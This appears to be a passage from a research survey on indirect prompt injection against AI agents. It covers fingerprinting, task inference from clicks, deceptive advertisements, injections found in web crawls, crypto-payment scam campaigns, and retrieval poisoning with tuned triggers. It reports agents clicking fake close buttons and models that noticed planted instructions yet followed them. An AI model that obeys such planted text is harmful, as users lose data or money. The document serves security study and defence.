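| Li and colleagues | Answers to questions in the service's own field | 27 | 80.6% (92.1% within the top five) |
| White and colleagues | A few turns of ordinary conversation | 6 | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tool arguments and error messages | 6 | 65.2% with one probe, 92.8% with ten, 96% with 50 |
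| Wang, Xie and colleagues | The full record of a coding agent's run | 24 | 91.4% to 98.9%, depending on the harness |

The last two rows assume a view of the agent that an outsider does not have of someone else's installation. Zhao and colleagues' tester reads the arguments of each tool call, and Wang, Xie and colleagues' tester runs the agent on a computer they control. An outsider could buy a copy of an agent and run it on their own computer to find out which model the vendor uses, but could not do this with the assistant behind the support inbox, whose tool calls are invisible from outside.

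The numbers in the table also depend on the true model being among the candidates. When Wang, Xie and colleagues included models that their system had no records of, its balanced accuracy was about 80%. New models appear every few weeks, so an attacker has to keep collecting samples. Relying on old samples may lead to a wrong identification with a high confidence score.

### What a website learns from visiting agents

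An outsider who runs a website can record what a visiting browsing agent clicks, how it scrolls and how long it pauses, without starting a conversation with it. Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon while a script in each page recorded their actions. They then trained a classifier to identify the model from these records.

The highest reported F1 score, 96%, is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks. F1 combines how often an identification is right with how many of a model's visits the classifier identifies. The average over all models and tasks was 0.75 for complete visits, where guessing would give about 0.07. The average was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so a site's operator can learn little from an agent that opens one page and leaves.

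Most of the information was in the timing. Random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy. A change of harness was a more serious obstacle. A classifier trained on agents using one harness did little better than chance on agents using another, though training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An attacker may therefore need to identify the product before the model. *FP-Agent* (2026) studies how to distinguish seven browsing agents by their browser characteristics and behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds evidence from lower levels of the connection, such as request timing and encryption setup.

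A website's operator can also ask visiting agents for information. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers to identify AI agents that break into computers. The host was the defender in this case, but it had no more access than an outsider running a website, because it saw only the requests that arrived. The decoys required an agent to state its model, or to write a short text such as a change record, before it could get what it was looking for. The agents' statements and writing style together identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A separate test identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, using methods such as holding a request open to see when the agent gave up.

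An attacker can do this with modest resources. Lugoloobi and colleagues came close to full accuracy with less than a third of their training visits, and an attacker can produce such visits by running the agents privately. They also note that a site could identify a visitor's model first and then show harmful content only to the model it targets, so an auditor using another model would never see it. But the method requires running a script on the page, so someone who can only post a review on a shop's website cannot use it.

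### Inferring the user's task

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* shows that the user's request can leak through the pages an agent chooses to open, even though it seems the safest of the five secrets because it passes only between the user and the agent. In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 in children. While researching immune responses, the agent follows a reference to the attacker's site. There it chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis" on the next page. The attacker can infer part of the user's question from these choices in the server log, although the agent has sent nothing that a filter would recognise as private.

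An agent's choice among k links reveals at most log₂ k bits, so a choice among four reveals at most two. In tests with four links, the attacker inferred the right topic from the agent's choice in 93.8% of the trials in which the agent responded. The attacker was right in 67.9% of such trials when using the order of requests and in 58.6% when using their timing.

Six choices among four links could in principle distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096 different tasks. But if each reading is right 93.8% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only about 68% of the time. The full system, called SNOOP, therefore keeps a tree of hypotheses about the task, refines it with each response and tries again when a probe fails. SNOOP was tested against four agents, each with three models, on 500 questions from the StackExchange websites and 378 turns of longer conversations. The concepts it recovered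 from a user's question matched the real ones with an average F1 of 0.89, and its profiles of users scored 0.80. It needed about six probes per question.

Four existing defences changed these scores by less than 0.03, because the agent does nothing forbidden. The paper's own defence has the agent fetch the same pages for every task and then choose among them locally. This reduced the score for questions from 0.89 to 0.39.

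The measured accuracy depends on the agent following the link or pop-up that SNOOP's attacker can insert. An attacker whose own site is useful for the task would not need that link or pop-up, while one who relies on an ordinary comment might wait a long time for an agent to visit.

A site may also learn what happened earlier in an agent's session. *AgentTell* (2026) formalises a case in which an agent completes one step of a task on one website, then moves to a second. The second site offers one action for each possible secret, along with general actions that would complete the task equally well. If what the agent learned earlier makes it favour a specific action, its click reveals the secret. For example, an agent that had just read about a user's allergy might open a shop's page for that allergy when the general catalogue would have worked just as well.

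### The argument from a purchasable copy

Many studies give the attacker detailed knowledge of the target and justify this on the grounds that anyone can get the product. For example, *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker know the system prompt, the memory software and the tool interface, and argues that this is practical because an attacker can replicate a public deployment. The argument is reasonable, but it requires that an outsider can get a copy, that the copy resembles the target, and that the remaining differences do not determine whether the attack works.

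An attacker can easily get a copy of the target if it is a consumer product or an open-source agent. The support assistant is an off-the-shelf product, so a subscription is enough. Getting a copy is harder if a company has built its own agent with tools that exist nowhere else, or if a vendor sells only to businesses it has checked. In those cases, an attacker can build an imitation from documents and conversations with the agent, but has to guess at the parts they don't cover.

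Resemblance has to be judged item by item:

| Item | What a copy can show | What may differ at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's current default | The company may have selected another model, or the vendor may have changed it |
| System prompt | The vendor's instructions, often only in paraphrase | The company's own additions |
| Tools | Everything the product offers | Which tools the company has connected, and with what permissions |
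| Data format | The general layout, often exactly | Identifiers that the software generates afresh for each session |
| Checks | The product's default filters and confirmations | The company's mail filter and rules for approval |

ChatGPT Atlas labels the elements of a web page with random codes instead of consecutive numbers. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the agent would learn only that the codes are random and how long they are, not which code appears in the victim's session. In the tests reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacks on web-page data never succeeded against such codes unless the attacker had the right one. With the right code, they succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

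An attacker who can talk to the live system can check how closely a purchased copy resembles it. White and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, without any examples from the agents being compared. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher score than a non-matching pair. On hidden system prompts new to the model, the AUC was 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. On the public chatbots of five airlines, with the airlines' names removed, it was 0.927. An attacker could use the same test to compare a purchased copy with a company's chatbot, but not with an assistant that never replies to outsiders.

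The differences matter through c, the chance that content changes the agent's behaviour once the agent has read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has refined a message until it works on the copy 40% of the time. There is an even chance that the company's settings match the copy's, and if they don't, the message works 5% of the time. Then

c = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225.

A study that gives the attacker the company's exact settings would report 0.40, about 1.8 times the true figure. If the chance of a match were only one in ten, the true figure would be 0.085, and the study would overstate it nearly fivefold. None of the studies discussed here measures how often settings match in practice, so the size of this correction is unknown.

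Offline private testing is also hard to counter, as MITRE notes of attack preparation in general. But if the copy runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may notice the tests.

When an agent is widely sold, it is reasonable to assume that an outsider knows the product almost completely, but much less reasonable to assume they know a particular installation of it. Studies often call both kinds of knowledge "white-box", so readers have to check which kind the attacker had.

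### What a copy cannot reveal

The attacker usually writes the message before the employee has typed a request, so the attacker can't find out the exact request but can learn the range of likely ones. Support staff ask for much the same things every day, so an attacker who tests a message against ten typical requests will probably have covered most of them. Requests to a general research assistant vary far more, and a message tuned to one may be useless for the next.

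The attacker also cannot see private data. The attacker's copy contains their own test files, so it does not reveal which confidential documents the company holds, what they are called or whom the employee writes to. If an attack depends on naming a real colleague, the attacker must find that name elsewhere, perhaps on the company's website. The attacker does not need the name if the attack leaves the search to the agent, which can access the private data.

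The later course of the conversation is the hardest thing for an attacker to predict. The employee may ask a follow-up question or close the window, other emails may enter the context alongside the stranger's, and the model may respond differently to the same text. An attacker can run the copy many times to estimate how often a message works on average across these variations. However, the attacker cannot predict which of them will occur in the victim's session, and may never find out unless the agent sends a reply or contacts a server the attacker controls.

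## Where outsiders can place content, and what has been found there

Knowing how an agent works doesn't help an outsider who can't get text in front of it. The stranger in the earlier examples can easily reach the support assistant because it reads a public inbox. Malicious text on a website wouldn't reach the assistant, because it doesn't browse the web. Agents that search the web, review code or install their own tools give outsiders more places to put text.

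### The public channels

| Channel | What the outsider controls | What the outsider does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | Everything on it, including parts people can't see and what each visitor receives | Whether anyone visits |
| Comment, review or listing on someone else's site | A piece of text, sometimes an image | Its surroundings, and whether moderators remove it |
| Email or web form | The whole message, its recipient and its timing | Mail filters, and who or what opens the message |
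| Code issue or pull request | A public report of a problem, or a proposed change to the code | Whether the project's maintainers accept the change |
| Advertisement | Text, image and link, within the advertising platform's rules | Approval, and much of who sees it |
| Published tool or skill | Its name, description and instructions, often its code and later versions | Whether anyone installs it |

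Email, web forms and code issues let an attacker choose the target. With the other channels, the attacker mostly has to wait for an agent to come across the content. Many people have already given agents access to their email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had done so and 33% had given agents access to their web browsers.

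Anyone with a free account can usually open an issue or a pull request on a public code project. A coding agent that helps the maintainers review a proposed change reads it before they decide whether to accept it. Some text can also enter the agent's context without the agent opening a file. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* examined 12 agent harnesses and found that the material they load can include a project's directory listing and its recent commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes).

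### Owning a page and posting on one

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks on web agents, distinguishes two types of attacker. The first owns the website and can change anything on it, down to individual pixels. An attacker who has broken into a website counts as its owner because they have the same control. The second is a malicious user, such as a seller who uploads a product listing or someone who comments on a forum.

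A website's owner and its users are both outsiders with respect to the agent, but they can do different things to the page. One of the attacks in the benchmark places a nearly transparent form field on a page and tricks the agent into typing the user's personal details into it. A shop's customer can't add a form field to the shop's website, so that attack requires owning the site. Another attack uses ordinary posts on Reddit and issues on GitLab, a code-sharing site, which anyone can write. In a third, a seller uploads a product photo slightly altered so that the agent's captioning software produces a caption containing instructions.

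The line between malicious users and website owners isn't always easy to draw. Liu and colleagues put one attack, VPI, which uses pop-ups, emails and messages, under malicious users in their overview table but under website owners in their text. An attacker needs control of the page to show a pop-up but only an address to send an email, so a single success rate for VPI would mix attackers with quite different access.

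Owning a website gives an attacker more control than posting on someone else's, but often less reach. A new site is cheap to register, and almost nobody will visit it at first. A person who reviews a kettle on a large shop's website controls only one paragraph, but agents already have reason to open that page. Success rates measured with an owner's control therefore can't be applied to reviewers, and a reviewer's chance of being read can't be used to estimate the chance that an agent will read an obscure site.

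### Publishing a tool or skill

The publisher of a tool or skill has no privileges in an agent until someone installs the component. Agents load the name and short description of each installed skill into their context, and load the rest when they decide to use the skill. The publisher's text can therefore be present in sessions that have nothing to do with the publisher. If the component contains code, that code may run with the user's permissions, in which case the attack no longer depends on a model misreading text.

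The publisher of a skill is arguably still an outside attacker, because they need no account in the target system, no stolen password and no help from inside, and public marketplaces often do little vetting. The counterargument is that installing a skill grants its publisher access. The publisher can then place text in the agent's context at every session, which a member of the public cannot do.

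The two arguments concern different moments, so it seems best to treat the publisher as an outsider up to installation and to count installation as a step the attack must pass. That step remains even when an agent chooses its own skills. In the formula p = r × c × e, installation belongs in r, the chance that the agent reads the content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent user in 10,000 installs a malicious skill, and that the skill then does harm half the time. An experiment that starts with the skill installed would measure a 50% rate of harm, but the risk for a randomly chosen agent user is one in 20,000.

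Some publishers put malicious instructions in the components they offer for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and none ran code on installation, so the attacks relied on the skills' text. Among flagged MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 16% ran code on installation. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they do not show how common malicious components are overall.

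Ox also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer cannot verify the code. These publishers can change what a tool does after the victim has approved it, which commenters and email senders cannot do. Few of the servers seem to have started out harmless, though, since 82% were malicious in the first version that Ox observed.

### Buying an advertisement

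An advertiser can put text on other people's pages without owning them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdInject*, built an attack on this, partly in reaction to earlier experiments whose attackers they considered unrealistic. Those attackers could draw a pop-up anywhere on the screen, edit a site's code, know what the user had asked for, or use the internal parameters of the model. The advertiser in *AdInject* works under stricter conditions:

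- they know nothing about the agent or its task, and cannot interact with it;
- they may supply only text, images and a link, with no code that runs on the page;
- they have to use the same advertisement against every agent.

Wang and colleagues tested a deceptive advertisement on 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites. The advertisement said it was blocking content the agent needed and offered a close button that was really the advertiser's link. Agents running on GPT-4o clicked it in 73% to 94% of tasks, depending on whether they received the page as text, a screenshot or both. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked it in 38% to 67%. UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate computers, clicked in only 22% to 24% of tasks on a second benchmark.

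Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 ever clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement in the same place, so curiosity doesn't explain the clicks. They also never clicked an advertisement that directly told them to ignore their instructions and press the button. The advertisements that worked made the click look like a necessary part of the user's task. The advertiser could do better by having a model guess, from a site's homepage, what visitors usually want there. With text-only input, this raised Claude 3.7's click rate from 38% to 64%.

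The rate also depended on the advertisement's size. In one setting it was 94% when the advertisement filled about 8% of the screen and 38% when it filled 4%. With general warnings in the agent's instructions, the rate was still above 92%. A warning that named the specific button lowered it to 57% at best, and a defender would rarely know which button to name. The agents usually finished their tasks about as often as they did without the advertisement, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

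The experiment limits what the attacker knows and can write more strictly than earlier ones did, but it leaves out two other obstacles. A mock server inserted the advertisement into the pages the agents visited, so no advertising platform could reject it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms might. An attack also counted as successful if the agent only clicked the advertisement, which then closed and left the agent on the same page. The researchers argue that the remaining steps are easier because the attacker controls the page behind the link, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

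### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt injections that people had planted outside experiments. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

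The researchers first compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, drawn from earlier research and variations on it. They then searched for all of these phrases at once in every page and in the HTTP headers, which are technical fields that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, supplied further cases. The search produced 31,206 matches in all.

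Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand to decide whether each text served as an instruction to a machine or merely discussed one. They accepted matches in headers without this check because such phrases have no ordinary use there. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, fewer than half of the matches were kept.

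Of the three sources, only Common Crawl is suited to estimating how common the practice is, because Khodayari and colleagues searched the other two directly for the phrases. In Common Crawl they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also worked out who had placed the injections.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
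| Someone supplying content to a platform, such as a job advert or a marketplace listing | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user commenting or posting | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The last two rows both fall under what *WAInjectBench* calls the malicious user, who accounts for 19.4% of the injections. Comments make up a small share partly because every copy is counted, and an operator can put the same line on thousands of pages by changing one server setting, while a commenter writes one comment. Counting by host shows that posting injections on other people's pages is fairly widespread, with commenters responsible on 28% of the affected sites and operators on 63%.

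Most of the text is crude and repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections. The most common template asks the model to return random numbers. The researchers assigned each injection one or more aims. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the system reading the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. Objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work appeared in 4,093, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in a form. Promoting a product, a source or a person was the aim of 1,521, including 48 that recommended a job candidate. Only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to extract secrets. The aim of 2,632 was unclear.

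Khodayari and colleagues class disruptive text as offensive and text that protects data as defensive, but the two often appear on the same host. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have disruptive text and 1,795 have protective text, so at least 1,617 have both. Much of the disruptive text was probably written by site owners who resent scraping and aren't targeting anyone's agent.

About 70% of the injections are in places that browsers never display, such as headers and comments in the page's code. Just over half are in headers, where they can influence a model only if the software passes the headers to it. Of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, the researchers could confirm that 236 were visible to a human reader.

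The injected text tends to be old. Of the pages with copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures don't give the chance that newly planted text will last that long, because they cover only text that had survived until October 2025. The injections looked less durable in a later check. By January 2026, 34% of those in ordinary page elements had disappeared, in some cases because a listing had expired or the site had changed a form.

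A later search suggests that sites have continued to address machines through headers. ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports on a Signals Corps study of 217 million server responses from a 2026 edition of Common Crawl. Nearly 8,000 sites sent headers addressed to AI systems. Only some of these tried to manipulate the reader, so the number isn't comparable to the 2025 count of injections. One of the more alarming examples, which urged agents to run a command, came from a research project that uses its site as a trap for agents.

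### How often models obeyed the planted text

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4, to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, making 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer.

| Form of the page | Model followed the planted text | Model failed with an error |
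|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text were the most susceptible, following 8.0% of the injections. The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the plain-text injections. Across all four forms, the two closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials.

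The researchers attribute the difference between the forms to the clues that markup provides. A model has some reason to distrust a sentence inside an invisible element, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like any other. The researchers also caution that long pages often exceeded a model's capacity, so some low rates reflect failed trials rather than resistance. Excluding those trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4% and for full responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%, both still far below the rate for plain text.

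The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, but in six cases across the study, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These percentages are based on text found on real pages, which is their great advantage over rates for attacks that researchers wrote themselves. They do not measure harm to users, since a summary that switches to German counts as a success just as much as one that recommends a fraudulent shop. The models had no tools to misuse, and each distinct injection had equal weight, however many pages it appeared on.

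### What keyword search misses

A crawl of public pages excludes pages behind a login, including most social media. It also misses sites that show planted text only to targeted agents and harmless content to everyone else. The phrase list covered English wording documented in earlier work, so the search would miss text in other languages, coded text and text inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

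Of the injections the researchers collected, 99% were meant to replace the model's task outright. But the researchers had searched for phrases that do this, so the figure is weak evidence of what else people plant. Data injection may contain no instruction at all, and a forged price or a false claim of approval would match none of those phrases.

In *AdInject*, an order to discard instructions never worked, but a false claim about the user's task often did. Such false claims are also harder to search for. Of the 991 malicious text passages in *WAInjectBench*, 390 contain no explicit instruction, and Liu and colleagues found that existing detectors largely failed on such attacks. The low compliance rates on real pages may therefore reflect only the crudest planted content, and nobody has measured the rest.

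### Reports of criminal use

Several companies have looked for attackers. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl that used known phrases, classification by its Gemini model and a final human check. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, notes to deter crawlers, and site owners' experiments. The attempts at theft were few and simple, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may be only a handful of pages.

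Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew a more worrying conclusion from its own monitoring in March 2026. Its clearest case is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The motive is plainly criminal, since the hidden text protects a scam aimed at people. Other pages in the report carried text meant to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal.

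Unit 42 grades such cases by the author's apparent intent, because defenders can seldom see which attempts succeed. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore ranks as critical, even though hardly any agent that reads web pages could carry it out. Unit 42 classed 14.2% of the cases as attempts to destroy data. Google found similar commands and considered them unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's data also corrects one impression given by the web crawl, because the most common way of delivering the text, at 37.8%, was to leave it in plain view. A filter that looks only for hidden text would miss these pages.

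*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Sewani wrote for the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, describes further cases, including attempts to obtain a secret key for accessing online services and to direct donations to the page author's account. The list overlaps with Unit 42's, since the $5,000 payment request comes from the same website, so the cases in the two reports cannot simply be added together. Some entries look harmless. One is a hidden notice that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page, together with a request for a poem about corn. Sewani classes this as denial of service, but Khodayari and colleagues would probably have classed it as content protection. Sewani also takes shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same repetition on a much larger scale and found no evidence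 of coordination, and templates can also spread when people copy a well-known joke.

The strongest evidence of deliberate fraud comes from Zscaler, another security company, which documented two campaigns in July 2026. The first posed as documentation for a Python software library. SC Media reports that the site asked human visitors to pay for a developer key and gave AI agents separate, invisible instructions for paying a licence fee in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The second, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, imitated the cryptocurrency platform DeBank at a similar web address. Both operators had also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages, which a prankster would be unlikely to do.

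Zscaler tested the two sites on 26 models. Four failed to act properly on the first site, and two misjudged the second. These failure rates are much higher than those of most models in the tests on ordinary planted text, though the tasks were different. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for such attacks.

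### Planted text and confirmed losses

None of these findings documents a victim who lost money. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a working ad-review system, and Sewani names nobody whose agent paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, states that the Zscaler campaigns caused financial losses. The entry is poor evidence that anyone lost money, because its text is labelled as AI-generated and Zscaler's own key findings describe attempts to trick agents and failures in internal tests.

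TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case from October 2026 in which researchers at Forever Security found a planted instruction file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with this name and follow the instructions in them. This file contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to a user's accounts. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They could not establish how the file got there, but suspect that a compromised website made the browser download it. If so, the attacker needed control of a website but no access to the victim's computer.

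The lack of confirmed losses may mean that losses are rare, or that they go unrecognised or unreported. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note that documented incidents are few compared with the large academic literature, and that attackers still prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. They also point out that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. A company whose agent sends a document to a stranger may never connect the leak with an email that the agent read weeks before.

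The support inbox is among the least observed of these places, because anyone can crawl the public web but no researcher can search the private mail of thousands of companies for planted text. The public evidence for email consists largely of demonstrations. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, for example, reports a laboratory test on a single unprotected summariser. The number of such messages that strangers have already sent is unknown.

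## Whether the agent ever reads the planted content

A message that reaches the support inbox is not yet in the assistant's context. The inbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and the assistant loads only a handful for each request. The chance that the agent reads the planted message, r, depends largely on whether that message is among those loaded.

### How a search chooses what the model sees

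Assistants that search a large collection usually search by meaning. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model, turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector q. The system then scores each document vector d by cosine similarity,

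sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The K documents with the highest scores go into the context, where K is five or ten in the studies below. The language model never sees the rest.

Suppose each vector has three numbers, standing for warranties, kettles and orders to software. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a plain meaning. An employee asks how long the kettle warranty lasts, which gives q = (4, 3, 0). The system keeps the top three documents.

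| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty terms | (5, 2, 1) | 0.95 |
| Kettle manual | (3, 5, 1) | 0.91 |
| Earlier customer's email about a repair | (4, 1, 2) | 0.83 |
| Planted note ordering the assistant to forward a file | (0, 1, 5) | 0.12 |

The planted note ranks last, so the model has no chance to follow its instruction. If the stranger puts the same instruction inside a plausible question about the kettle's warranty, the note's vector might become (4, 3, 3). Its similarity then rises to 0.86, and it replaces the earlier customer's email in third place.

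### Unrelated text never reached the top five

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, argue that most earlier experiments avoid this stage. They describe three laboratory set-ups that guarantee reading:

- the malicious text is in the latest email, and the user asks the agent to respond to the latest email;
- the collection holds a single text, the malicious one;
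- the user's question contains special words that the attacker has tuned to call up the planted text.

Some real assistants work through the latest emails, so the first set-up can be realistic. The third only works if the attacker can influence what the user types, which an outsider normally can't do.

Chang and colleagues tested what happens without such help on 11 public collections from BEIR, a standard set of tests for search systems. The collections ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. The text was an order to answer "Yes" to everything, so it was unrelated to any of the questions. It never reached the top five.

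This result depends on the planted text being off-topic. In another test, Chang and colleagues planted false answers to the questions in three of the collections. Without any tuning, these reached the top five for 46%, 56% and 100% of the questions in the respective collections. A false answer is about the same subject as the question, so data injection can pass this stage much more easily than a bare command can. The same should hold for a participant's text, such as a job candidate's CV.

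### Text tuned to be found

Chang and colleagues divide a planted text into two parts. The attack fragment is meant to influence the agent. The trigger fragment is a short string of words used only to make the whole text similar to an expected question. An attacker can prepare the two separately, and a trigger tuned for one attack fragment also made texts with other attack fragments more similar to the question.

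The tuning requires only black-box access to the embedding model, which any paying customer of a commercial service has. The attacker submits text, gets a vector back and compares it with the vector of the expected question. They do not need to see the collection, the inner workings of the embedding model or the language model.

| Length of the trigger, in tokens | Average share of questions for which the text reached the top five |
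|---|---|
| 3 | 28.4% |
| 5 | 63.0% |
| 10 | 94.1% |

With ten tokens, the rate ranged from 74% to 100% across the collections. Tuning cost $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's embedding models and at most $0.76 with another service. In a separate test on one collection, the rate was close to 100% against all eight embedding models, so using a larger or newer model did not protect against the attack.

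The attack was less likely to work when the collection already held several good answers to the question. The total number of documents made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the largest collection, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity of 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and up to 0.82 where it failed. A company with plenty of material on a subject is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with a single thin page about it.

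### Predicting the question

The attacker still has to anticipate a particular question, but its exact wording matters fairly little. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions, the success rate fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections.

An attacker may not need an embedding model. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) copied words from the question into the planted documents. They planted five documents per question in two scientific collections and tested keyword search, search by meaning and a combination of both. At least one planted document reached the top ten results for 82% to 100% of the questions. Under combined search, a single document was enough to reach the top ten for 89% of the questions in one collection and all of them in the other.

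Sung and colleagues also varied how much of the question the attacker knew. For 162 longer questions with about 11 useful words each, copying two randomly chosen words into the five documents was enough in 39.5% of cases, and copying four was enough in 89.5%.

Chang and colleagues are more dismissive of copying the question, which worked only about 20% of the time on a collection whose queries average 193 words. But in most tasks in their own email experiment, emails that repeated the question always reached the top five. For questions of ordinary length, a stranger who guesses the subject and a few likely words probably doesn't need to tune the planted text.

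An attacker can fairly easily guess what people will ask the support assistant, whose users make similar requests every day, but an outsider cannot easily predict what a lawyer will ask about a confidential case.

### Matching the search system

Tuned text works best when the attacker has the same embedding model as the target. Chang and colleagues tuned triggers on one embedding model and tested them on others. Triggers tuned on OpenAI's model reached the top five results in 74% of cases on average across the models, but those tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five on OpenAI's model in only 10% of cases. The fingerprinting methods described earlier don't reveal which embedding model a product uses, because they identify the language model, and the embedding model may not be detectable from the product's answers.

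Thornton's *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found the same dependence in a network security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents. Texts always succeeded when tuned with the system's own embedding model and always failed when tuned for other collections, though he tried only three scenarios.

Many search systems combine vector search with keyword matching. Chang and colleagues did not test this combination, but Thornton did, using an attack that works only if two planted documents both appear in the top five results. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, the attack succeeded in 38% of 50 attempts against vector search alone and in none against the combined search. When he tuned the documents for both kinds of search, the attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts on a smaller sample of the forum's posts.

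Keyword matching seems to stop text tuned only for vector search, because the tuned words may not appear in the question. Sung and colleagues' results show that it is much less effective against an attacker who copies the question's words. Thornton added keywords to his two vector-tuned documents without success, but his attack needed both to be retrieved.

### The email experiment

Chang and colleagues then tested the whole sequence on one employee's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company email. A language model wrote ten questions that the employee might ask, such as how to correct errors in recorded deals. For each question, the researchers planted one malicious email. In the most serious version, the email was designed to make the agent run a program that sends out an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers.

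Chang and colleagues' headline success rate against GPT-4o is over 80%, though their detailed results show 80%, with a standard deviation of seven points. That rate is for a team of agents in which one searched the mail and another ran code. A single agent using GPT-4o ran the program in only 2% to 4% of attempts, although the email reached the top five every time. Retrieval was equally successful in both cases, so the difference lies in c, the chance that reading changes behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a teammate's request and never saw the email behind it.

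GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-5 and GPT-6 generations. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) replayed emails from a public attack competition on several models. GPT-4o made the unauthorised tool call in 58% of cases, compared with 22.8% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to current agents. The retrieval results do not become outdated in the same way, because they depend on the embedding model and the ranking, and the language model only writes the search query.

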